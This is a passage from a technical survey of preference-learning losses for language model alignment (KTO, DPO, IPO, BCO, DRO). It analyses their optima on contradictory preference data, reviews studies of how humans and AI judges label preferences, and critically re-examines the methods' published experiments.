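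As with the Mallows loss, this weighting reduces the effect of wrong labels, but also of correct ones that are hard to learn. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to work better than KTO on preference data with little noise and few contradictions. To reduce underfitting, they suggest a lower beta and more passes through the data. At a beta of 0.01, the answer 60 nats below the reference point has 92% of the maximum weight.

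Long answers stop affecting training sooner than short ones because an implicit reward is a sum over tokens. If each token's log-probability changes by 0.1 nats on average, the log-probability of a 600-token answer changes by 60 nats, compared with 1 nat for a ten-token answer.

### Values that preferences do not determine

Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that rewards differing only by a constant for each prompt can give different human values, even though they lead to the same optimal policy and the same Bradley-Terry preferences. They think this may help explain why KTO's advantage over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4.

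The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed when the rewards change. If the reference point is the average reward for the prompt, as in KTO's theoretical definition, adding 2 to every reward also adds 2 to the reference point, and the values stay the same. The optimal policy is also the same with or without this change, so the theorem is no reason to expect better answers from KTO.

### Contradictory preferences

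The remaining theorem deals with people who disagree. Suppose a share $p$, more than half, prefers answer A to B and the rest prefer B. Ethayarajh and colleagues turn each comparison into two labels, marking the preferred answer desirable and the other undesirable. They prove that DPO's optimal policy gives B more probability than A if

$$p^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(A) < (1-p)^{1/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)$$

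whereas a KTO update with equal weights raises the probability of A relative to B. They conclude that KTO has better worst-case behaviour on contradictory data.

This compares the end of DPO training with a single step of KTO training, but a single step of DPO also favours the majority. At the reference policy the log-ratio gap is zero, and the slope of the average DPO loss is $-\beta(p - \tfrac12)$, which is negative whenever a majority prefers A. With 60% preferring A and a beta of 0.1, the initial slope with respect to the log-odds has magnitude 0.01 for DPO and 0.005 for KTO, counting the losses of both answers. If the reference policy gives A only 1%, both methods raise A's probability from the start, but DPO stops when it reaches 37%, still less than half. To see whether KTO does better, we need to find its optimum too.

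### The 60/40 case

In the running example, 60% of people prefer A, the reference policy gives A and B 50% each, and beta is 0.1. After the conversion to single labels, 60% of A's labels and 40% of B's are desirable. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, the loss for the two answers together is

$$1 - 0.2\,\sigma\big(\beta(s_A - z_0)\big) + 0.2\,\sigma\big(\beta(s_B - z_0)\big)$$

The loss falls whenever $s_A$ rises or $s_B$ falls, and shifting probability from B to A does both. It is therefore lowest when A has all the probability. This holds for any beta, any reference policy that gives both answers some probability, and any majority above 50%. Recomputing the reference point during training doesn't prevent this, since the update favours A at every value of $z_0$.

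With the reference point at zero, training towards that optimum looks like this:

| Probability of A | KTO loss | Push on the log-odds, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference policy) | 1.000 | 100% |
| 73% (IPO's optimum) | 0.995 | 100% |
| 98% (DPO's optimum) | 0.981 | 98% |
| 99.99% | 0.956 | 84% |
| 100% | 0.897 | 0% |

When the reference policy gives A a probability of only 1%, KTO's optimum recovers the majority's choice, while DPO's does not. However, KTO's optimum is the same whether the majority is 51% or 99%.

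Only saturating gradients and limited training therefore keep the policy close to the reference. At a beta of 0.1, saturation does little at first, and the push has lost only 2% of its strength when A reaches 98%. At a beta of 1, it has lost 84% by that point. In KTO, beta affects only how fast the policy moves away, while in DPO and IPO it also determines where the policy stops. The learning rate and the number of steps therefore matter a lot. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that performance depends more on the learning rate than on any other setting. Stopping early also preserves some information about the size of the majority, because the push is proportional to $2p-1$. At the start, it is about five times as strong for a 99% majority as for a 60% one.

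Unequal weights can move the optimum from certainty to a split between the two answers. If $\lambda_D$ is twice $\lambda_U$, the net effect of the labels is to push up the probability of both answers, A four times as strongly as B, and the loss is lowest when A has a probability of about 80%. As $\lambda_D$ grows further, the optimal probability of A approaches 60%, the same as from imitating the desirable answers.

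The all-or-nothing solution also arises with more than two answers. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) treats alignment losses as estimates of the distance between the distributions of desirable and undesirable answers. Putting the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) into its formula gives a loss of KTO's form, with equal weights and a reference point of zero. The paper's general solution then assigns an implicit reward of plus infinity to answers that are more common among desirable answers than undesirable ones, and minus infinity to those that are less common.

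*Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025) objects that KTO still assumes a model of human preferences, even though it needs no pairs. Its method estimates a density ratio instead, but a successor, *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), reports that training with this method is unstable.

### Binary Classifier Optimization

Single labels can also be treated as an ordinary classification problem. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use $\beta s_\theta(y)$ as the score of a classifier that tells desirable answers from undesirable ones. For a desirable answer $y_w$ and an undesirable answer $y_l$, the standard classification loss is

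$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta s_\theta(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta s_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

Jung and colleagues prove that this is always larger than the DPO loss for the same two answers. Writing $a = \beta s_\theta(y_w)$ and $b = -\beta s_\theta(y_l)$, the classification loss is the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}$$

and the DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms alone. Driving the classification loss down therefore forces the DPO loss down as well, and the two terms of the classification loss can come from different prompts.

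The bound can be very loose. If the scores of the desirable and undesirable answers are 3 and 1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the classification loss is 1.36, because the undesirable answer has a positive score. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the DPO loss unchanged and reduces the classification loss to 0.63. The best shift for a pair is the midpoint of its scores. When answers are not paired, Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) shifts scores by $\delta$, the midpoint between the average scores of desirable and undesirable answers, smoothed over training. On two preference datasets and two base models, Jung and colleagues found that the shift improved win rates over the plain classification loss. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) credits the shift with keeping gradients informative across examples.

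BCO also corrects for differences between the prompts. If a model writes well but codes badly, most thumbs-up labels will come from writing prompts and most thumbs-down labels from coding prompts, and the classifier might learn to recognise the topic. BCO therefore estimates the probability $p(\text{up}\mid x)$ that a prompt comes from the thumbs-up data, using a small text-embedding model and logistic regression, and weights the undesirable examples by the odds:

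$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{up}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta s_\theta(y) - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{down}}\left[\frac{p(\text{up}\mid x)}{p(\text{down}\mid x)}\,\log\sigma\big(\delta - \beta s_\theta(y)\big)\right]$$

If a prompt has a 20% chance of belonging to the thumbs-up data, a thumbs-down on it gets a weight of 0.25. The correction assumes that the two datasets differ only in their prompts, not in the kind of answers given to each prompt.

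BCO's shift has the same role as KTO's reference point, but it is computed from the labelled answers themselves and can be negative. The more important difference is that BCO's loss includes a logarithm and KTO's does not. For a desirable answer 30 nats below the reference point, with beta at 0.1, the gradient weight is 0.095 in BCO and 0.0045 in KTO. Hard examples therefore continue to affect training under BCO, as do mislabelled ones.

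The logarithm also gives BCO a finite optimum. In the 60/40 case, $\delta$ lies halfway between the scores of A and B, and the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta h/2) = 0.6$. The gap is then 8.11 nats, twice DPO's, and A gets 99.97% of the probability. So minimizing an upper bound on the DPO loss can give a different result from minimizing the DPO loss.

### Direct Reward Optimization

Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), the method that Richemond and colleagues propose, keeps the sum $Z(x)$ and learns it. For the RLHF optimum, the reward of an answer equals $\beta s^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$. DRO trains a second network, $V(x)$, to predict the last term, and minimises the squared error:

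$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - V(x) - \beta s_\theta(y)\big)^2\Big]$$

The reward can be any number. For thumbs-up data, it is 1 for a desirable answer and can be 0 for an undesirable one. Richemond and colleagues prove that the RLHF policy and the true $V$ together are the loss's only optimum if the data contain every answer the reference policy can give and no others. As with IPO, real datasets are far from meeting this condition.

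In ordinary reinforcement learning, subtracting a baseline such as $V(x)$ only reduces noise. Here the answers come from a fixed dataset rather than the policy, so a wrong $V$ biases the result. Richemond and colleagues show that the error in the policy's log-probabilities is at most proportional to the error in $V$ divided by beta. Using a single value for all prompts would be harmless only if their true values were equal. When they restricted DRO to one value per batch, its win rate against the SFT model fell from 76.6% to 72.1%.

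They also compared DRO with KTO, using T5 language models and UltraFeedback. The judge, Google's PaLM 2 model, preferred DRO's answers 63.4% of the time at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss function, because DRO learned from the numerical ratings while KTO received only a label for whether each rating exceeded the batch average.

DRO is closely related to IPO. With two answers to the same prompt, $V(x)$ cancels and the loss becomes a squared error between a reward difference and a log-ratio gap. Replacing the reward difference with a preference label gives IPO. However, DRO treats a whole answer as one action. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) points out that this merges the rewards for individual reasoning steps into one total, which loses the information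 about where the answer went wrong.

In the 60/40 case, with rewards of 1 and 0, A's labels average 0.6 and B's average 0.4. DRO's gap is their difference divided by beta, or 2.0 nats. The five losses therefore have very different optima on the same data at the same beta of 0.1:

| Method | Data | Log-ratio gap at the optimum (nats) | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Pairs | 1.0 | 73% |
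| DRO | Single answers | 2.0 | 88% |
| DPO | Pairs | 4.05 | 98% |
| BCO | Single answers | 8.11 | 99.97% |
| KTO, equal weights | Single answers | infinite | 100% |

Changing beta can give the first four methods the same gap in this example. DRO with a beta of 0.2 and BCO with a beta of about 0.81 would both match IPO's gap of 1.0 nat. No value of beta does this for KTO, so a developer who wants a similar policy from KTO has to stop training early or change the class weights.

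## How people judge answers: what feedback data say about the models' assumptions

The 60/40 example assumes how people judge the two answers, but real judgements may follow other rules. Feedback data can disprove assumptions such as one reward scale fitting everyone's choices, but they cannot show how much a false assumption harms a trained model, because a policy can improve even when its loss function models the annotators incorrectly.

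### Transitivity and the single reward scale

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to B and 60% prefer B to C. Three assumptions of increasing strength predict how many prefer A to C:

| Assumption | Share who prefer A to C |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | at least 50% |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | at least 60% |
| Bradley-Terry | 69% |

Any reward function that agrees with the majority on every pair needs weak transitivity. Strong transitivity is the condition under which IPO orders answers correctly for every comparison pool. DPO and Plackett-Luce models assume exact probabilities: if 60% of people prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, about 69% must prefer A to C. Tests of these assumptions are easy to misread because most take transitivity as the null hypothesis. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) points out that failing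 to reject it may only mean that there are too few data.

The classic evidence for cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky, who reported in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles formed cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reexamined his data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was still lacking. Someone who changes their mind between trials can produce a cycle without ever holding cyclic preferences.

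Researchers can also design options that lead people to choose in cycles. Take three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes: $2, $4 or $9 in the first, $1, $6 or $8 in the second, and $3, $5 or $7 in the third. All three pay $5 on average. But the first is likely to pay more than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first, each with probability 5/9. A person who always picks the likelier winner will therefore prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2016) used lotteries inspired by this paradox and found that cycles could be the most common pattern. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) argues that the tests applied to these data, from 100 people and 11 triples of gambles, cannot properly compare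 intransitive people with people who switch between consistent orders.

A reward model learns from pooled labels, which may not fit a single reward scale even if each annotator is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. For people with strict rankings, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can capture the majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle.

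AI judges, which label much of today's preference data, do produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin tosses would give.

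*ELSPR* (2025) attributes such cycles partly to answers of nearly equal quality and partly to conflicting criteria. A judge who prefers whichever answer is better on two of three qualities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, just as a majority of three voters can. The cycles may still cancel out in large samples. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgements over all instructions, they found no cycle among 20 models.

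In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested strong transitivity by asking seven open models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were too large for any single ordering with independent noise to explain, and a mixture of several orderings often predicted new choices better. These items are not answers to prompts, so the size of the effect may differ in preference datasets.

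In human judgements of chatbots, the clearest failure is that the gap between two models' scores does not reliably predict how often one beats the other. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They fitted one Bradley-Terry score per model and found that the stronger of two related models won more often than the scores implied. Its log-odds of winning were 1.37 times the predicted value between versions of one model, and 1.26 times between sizes of one generation. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. One explanation is that similar answers share most of their strengths and faults, so users judge them on the few details that differ.

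An assumption can be clearly false and still make little difference for a particular purpose. Models that permit cycles predicted new Arena votes hardly any better than Bradley-Terry did, and correcting the misfit in spacing moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard.

It is unclear whether the same misfit affects reward models, because they score single answers rather than whole models. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found that pairs from the same policy were 1.17 times as decisive as other pairs, but the effect was not clear in the training data alone.

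### Near-copies among three answers

Arena users see two answers at a time, so their votes cannot test independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assumption that makes Plackett-Luce models mishandle near-duplicates. Bakshi and colleagues therefore gave four AI judges sets of three answers to 200 prompts. For two unrelated answers, A and B, they measured how the odds of B being preferred to A changed when the third answer was closely related to A instead of being another unrelated answer.

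The log-odds rose by 0.10. An exact copy of an answer that took half of the original's votes would raise them by 0.69, so the axiom failed in the expected direction but by much less than in this textbook case. Within single prompts the average shift was only 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero, although two of the four judges showed a clear effect. Human data are more limited. In the PRISM dataset, where 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen, the shift was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

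A small bias can still matter after training. When beta is 0.1, an error of 0.10 in a fitted reward difference adds 1 nat to DPO's optimal log-ratio gap.

### Disagreement and ties

In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. After the researchers excluded the person who agreed least with the others, the remaining five had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed more about whether a difference mattered than about its direction. In 63% of their conflicts, one person called a tie and another picked a winner. When two people both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa (a similar measure for two people) of 0.68.

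People also contradict themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two AI answers to their own past questions, one of which drew on personal memories. Ten of them returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons, choosing the same side in 68%. If a person picks the answer they favour with probability $p$ each time, two choices match with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, so a 68% match implies that $p$ is 80%. The same calculation for each strength of preference shows what the losses should aim for at a beta of 0.1:

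| First judgement | Same side after three days | Implied $p$ | DPO gap (nats) | IPO gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 71% | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 85% | 17.0 | 3.5 |
| All | 51 of 75 | 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| One label, taken as certain | – | 100% | infinite | 5.0 |

The calculation treats all pairs in a row as equally hard and counts a switch to "about the same" as a reversal. With so few repeats, the difference between slight and strong preferences could be due to chance. Even so, treating a single label as certain overstates the target under both losses, by a few nats for IPO and without limit for DPO. KTO with equal weights has an infinite optimal gap in every row.

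Collecting more labels per pair helps but costs more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) required three to five independent annotators for each comparison and involved more than 6,400 people. Even five labels can fail to show disagreement. If 80% of people prefer one answer, all five annotators will choose it 33% of the time.

Ties are common when people are allowed to declare them. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three Arena datasets with 106,000, 24,000 and 30,000 votes, and 30% to 40% of the votes in each were draws. The share was 18% in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Developers who discard ties lose these data. If they force people to choose instead, they add labels that may be little better than random, and DPO, IPO and KTO give those labels the same starting weight as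 any others.

Tang and colleagues warn against reading a draw as a sign that two models are equally able. Draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but hardly related to how close the models' ratings were. Ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions by 1% to 3%. A draw can still be useful evidence when a developer is training on the answers rather than rating the models, because two correct answers to an easy question deserve similar rewards.

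AI judges may pick a winner even when two answers are almost equally good. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. Preference data labelled this way would contain fewer ties than human votes.

### Ratings against comparisons

The KTO experiments also used preference pairs split into desirable and undesirable answers. This assumes that people who saw each answer alone would judge the preferred one desirable and the rejected one undesirable.

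Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the pairs. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgements in each format and turned the ratings into preferences:

| Result | Share of pairs |
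|---|---|
| Both formats favour the same answer | 27.3% |
| Both formats give a tie | 13.3% |
| One format gives a tie, the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The formats favour opposite answers | 14.2% |

The paper's main finding is that the formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs, but most of these conflicts involved a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo was similarly inconsistent, and its results disagreed on 58% of 42,000 comparisons.

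Different people did the ratings and the comparisons, so ordinary disagreement could explain much of the mismatch. Bansal and colleagues also compared a fourth person's choices with the majority of three others in the same format and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. The same scoring gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since two group verdicts should agree more often than one person and a group. Even so, any effect of the format is likely to be much smaller than the headline result suggests.

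Whether people compare answers or rate them one at a time probably still has some effect on their judgments. In one example, the people who compared two answers favoured the denser one, while the people who rated it alone marked it down for its density. The format also affected an evaluation of trained systems. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, with GPT-3.5-Turbo providing both kinds of feedback, and used each model to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, the comparison-trained system won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained one 39.2%. When people rated the answers instead, the two systems scored nearly the same. A developer who tests only with comparisons may therefore overstate the advantage of training on comparisons.

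For KTO, the level of the ratings is a bigger concern than their order. About 80% of the answers scored above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Converting every pair into KTO labels would mark half of all answers undesirable. Even if that half included every answer rated 4 or below, about 60% of the answers in it would be rated above 4. These labels are wrong about the individual answers, but they may still help training if making the weaker of two good answers less likely improves the policy.

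### The reliability and cost of rankings

None of these studies asked people to order long lists, so they don't show whether rankings of four to nine answers, like those used for InstructGPT, are as reliable as single comparisons. The Plackett-Luce model predicts that people repeat a whole ranking less often than a single comparison. If three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it predicts that a person who ranks them twice will give the same full order 32% of the time, but will put two answers with adjacent rewards in the same order 61% of the time.

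The Plackett-Luce likelihood allows for some inconsistency, but it applies the same reward scale to every choice in a ranking. If tired annotators place the last few answers carelessly, the later choices are noisier than the first, and the model doesn't account for the difference.

Bansal and colleagues spent $1,000 on 4,000 human ratings and 2,000 comparisons, at a wage of $18 an hour. That is about 17 cents per judgement, or about 33 seconds if the whole sum went on wages. They don't give separate times for ratings and comparisons. At 33 seconds each, comparing all 36 pairs among nine answers would take about 20 minutes. An annotator who assumes preferences are transitive can rank all nine answers with at most 19 comparisons, which would take about ten minutes.

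AI feedback was much cheaper. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 24,600 ratings cost $150, or 0.6 cents each, and its 46,500 comparisons cost $600, or 1.3 cents each. Each comparison took two queries, one for each order of the answers, to control for the effect of position. At these prices, rating five answers to a prompt would cost about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs would cost about 13 cents.

### Loss aversion and the reference point

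"Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization", which introduced KTO, says that the value function for money almost certainly differs from the way people perceive text. The feedback studies above do not measure a value function for text. Ordinary labels could not reveal one, because a thumbs-down records that an answer fell short but not how much it bothered the reader.

A direct test could imitate the gambles of prospect theory by offering people a choice between an ordinary answer and a coin toss between a better and a worse one. With Tversky and Kahneman's median values, a person would accept the toss only if the improvement were at least about 2.5 times as large as the deterioration. But answer quality has no unit like the dollar, and ratings could supply one only if the step from 3 to 4 meant as much to people as the step from 5 to 6.

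The reference point may move, but the evidence is weak. Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of two answers shown together, and the preferences from these ratings conflicted with those from separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. People may judge an answer against the one shown next to it, but ordinary disagreement could produce the same result.

Even if people had a stable reference point for judging text, developers would still need evidence that KTO's estimate, which comes from mismatched prompts and answers, corresponds to it.

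## The proposers' own experiments on language models

The inventors of these methods have also tested them on language models, usually by comparing a policy trained with the new loss to one trained with DPO. Most of the tests of KTO and the first tests of IPO date from 2024 and used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are now of historical interest. The tests of the robust ranking method and the online version of KTO are newer, from 2025 and 2026, but also used fairly small models.

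### KTO and DPO on Pythia and Llama models

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four Pythia models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama models (7, 13 and 30 billion). They combined three public preference datasets (Anthropic-HH, OpenAssistant and SHP) and, for KTO, split every pair into one desirable and one undesirable answer. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to test prompts with the answers that SFT would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. People had written many of these targets, so even a 50% win rate was hard to reach.

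A preliminary experiment had already suggested that labels of good and bad might be enough. It included an offline version of PPO that learned from fixed answers and assigned a reward of +1 to every preferred answer and −1 to every rejected one. This crude method matched DPO on every model except Llama 30B, although it was sensitive to its settings. In the same experiment, preference training brought virtually no improvement over SFT alone for models of up to 7 billion parameters.

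After SFT, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every size. Without SFT, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was statistically significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the methods perform differently, but parameter count can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Pythia model is bigger than Llama 7B.

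KTO's advantage over DPO was clearest without SFT. DPO-trained models then tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, which made their answers much longer, while KTO kept answer length roughly constant. GPT-4 judged answers partly on conciseness, so this rambling probably explains part of the gap. Developers who run SFT first, as is standard, would mostly avoid the problem.

KTO without SFT was also competitive with KTO after SFT on Llama 13B and 30B, which was not true of any other method tested. Results on newer models are mixed. On AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with a reference model's, Llama 3 8B scored 11.3% without SFT and 10.6% with it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it scored 57.9% without SFT and 60.2% with it. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct scored 20.4% without SFT and 32.4% with it.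 Beta also differed between these runs, so SFT may not account for the whole difference.

### Replacing DPO with KTO on Zephyr

The most striking numbers in the KTO paper come from Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained it for one pass through UltraFeedback and changed only the loss. They also trained several altered versions of KTO to see which parts of it mattered:

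| Method | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at zero | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic value | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
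| KTO, linear value | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

Scores on the other two benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and HumanEval for programming, hardly changed. The largest difference between KTO and DPO was on GSM8K, where KTO scored 13.5 points higher. On TydiQA, which tests question answering in several languages, KTO scored 5.3 points lower than DPO, a result that appears only in the paper's appendix.

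All the GSM8K scores in the table are multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with a test of 200 questions. If so, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a lead as large as KTO's over DPO, but it could easily explain the 4-point drop after fixing the reference point at zero. The evidence that KTO benefits from estimating the reference point is therefore weak.

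The shape of the value function mattered more. In the logarithmic version, the loss for a desirable answer is $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_\theta(y)-z_0))$, so the gradient stays large for the answers that the policy gets most wrong. This version is close to BCO's loss, with KTO's reference point in place of BCO's shift. Its average score was 36.4, almost the same as DPO's. In this experiment, KTO's lead therefore depended on a value function that flattens out for large losses, and not on single labels alone. This fits the idea that KTO benefits from ignoring examples that are hard to learn and may have the wrong label. The table has only one run of each version, though, so another seed could change the result.

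With a linear value function, every example keeps the same weight however far the policy has moved. Training can then lower the probability of undesirable answers without limit, and the BBH score collapsed to 6.1. Rafailov and colleagues had seen similar degeneration when they removed the weight from DPO's gradient.

The experiment is also a rough test of loss aversion. With desirable and undesirable answers weighted equally, the model scored 52.6 on BBH and 53.5 on GSM8K. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave desirable answers half the weight of undesirable ones, close to the ratio that prospect theory implies, the scores fell to 30.5 and 47.0. Giving desirable answers twice the weight also lowered the scores, to 45.3 and 43.0.

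A version of KTO without a reference model saves memory. With a desirable weight of 1.75, it scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH, but weights of 1.5 and 2.0 each lowered its scores by several points.

### Tests without matching pairs

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested whether KTO benefited from its paired data by keeping only one answer to each prompt. On Zephyr, this halved the data and lowered the average score by just 0.2 points.

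All the experiments used a batch size of 32. If that meant 32 pairs for DPO and 32 single answers for KTO, KTO took twice as many training steps in one pass through the data, which could have contributed to its lead. In the one-answer test, the number of steps would have been equal, and KTO still scored 10 points higher than DPO on GSM8K. Extra steps are therefore unlikely to explain most of the lead.

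They repeated the test with Mistral 7B on OpenAssistant, where it removed 72% of the training data. GPT-4 again compared the answers with the SFT targets:

| Method | Win rate, with 90% interval |
|---|---|
| DPO | 60.0% ± 3.7 |
| KTO, all answers | 65.2% ± 3.6 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 63.1% ± 3.6 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues write that KTO with one answer per prompt still outperforms DPO, but its lead of 3.1 points is within the margin of error. The safer conclusion is that KTO did about as well as DPO with far less data.

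Human judges saw a larger difference between DPO and the full version of KTO. For 214 prompts, workers at an annotation service compared each method's answers with the SFT targets. They preferred KTO's answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1%, a difference significant at the 5% level. GPT-4 agreed with individual human judgements only about two thirds of the time, which is a reason for caution about results that rest on GPT-4 alone.

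In another test, KTO's proposers discarded 90% of the desirable answers before training Llama 7B, leaving one desirable answer for every ten undesirable ones. They raised the weight of the desirable answers to 13.33 to compensate, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full dataset. This shows that KTO can cope with very unbalanced feedback. However, outperforming DPO here is weak evidence of quality, because preference training had added almost nothing to SFT at this model size.

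Neither test used feedback that people had given on single answers. Each label still came from a comparison that the answer had won or lost, even when the other answer had been removed from the data. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from real users could be noisier and depend more on the prompt, since users may reject most answers to a hard question and accept most answers to an easy one.

Undesirable answers seem to contribute to KTO's performance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues used KTO to train a model on desirable answers only, the results were similar to SFT on the same data, with average scores of 31.1 for KTO and 29.7 for SFT.

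### Online IPO on summaries

Azar and colleagues did not train a language model when they proposed IPO. Several of them then worked with Calandriello and colleagues on an experiment in summarizing articles. The policy was a T5 model with 770 million parameters. At each step it generated two summaries of an article, and a preference model with 3 billion parameters estimated the probability that people would prefer the first. The preference model was trained on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries.

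Calandriello and colleagues compared online IPO and IPO-MD with online versions of DPO and SLiC (a loss that stops pushing once the gap reaches a margin). They also included Nash-MD-PG, a reinforcement-learning method that seeks the same equilibrium as IPO-MD, and ordinary reinforcement learning against a reward model. Google's PaLM 2 judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each match:

| Opponent | Win rate of online IPO | Win rate of IPO-MD |
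|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| SLiC | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| Nash-MD-PG | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 79.1% | 77.8% |

Online IPO beat IPO-MD 51.5% of the time, a margin within the variation between training runs. Mixing in the reference policy, as IPO-MD does, therefore brought no measurable benefit.

Calandriello and colleagues tuned the methods more carefully than in many such tests. They tried the same five values of beta, from 0.1 to 10, for IPO, DPO and SLiC, and evaluated checkpoints throughout training. They then repeated the best configuration with three random seeds and judged the results on new prompts. IPO did best with a beta of 1 and DPO with a beta of 5. Near an even split, DPO needs a beta about four times as large as IPO's for similar regularisation, so these two settings are roughly equal in strength. A mismatch in regularisation is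 therefore not an obvious explanation for IPO's lead over DPO.

Two of the other methods compared with IPO may have been weaker than necessary. SLiC did best at a beta of 10, the highest value in the search, and might have done better at a higher one. The reinforcement-learning baseline was chosen for its performance against the SFT model after 10,000 steps, whereas the other methods could train for up to 30,000 steps and were selected for beating that baseline. The win rates of nearly 80% therefore probably overstate IPO's advantage over reinforcement learning.

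Both losses used an estimated probability for every pair instead of a single label, so the experiment did not test the problem IPO was meant to solve. IPO's success must come from another difference, such as its use of win rates instead of log-odds, and may not carry over to offline training on single labels.

Calandriello and colleagues also take the results as a sign that IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash equilibrium than the other methods. Winning against five particular opponents doesn't establish this. A direct test would be to train new opponents to beat each policy.

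Online versions of IPO and DPO did much better than offline versions, but the set-up strongly favoured the online versions. The SFT model could already write good summaries, so the first answers it sampled were useful training data. The experiment also used only one task and one small policy, so it is weak evidence about general assistants.

### Rankings of four answers

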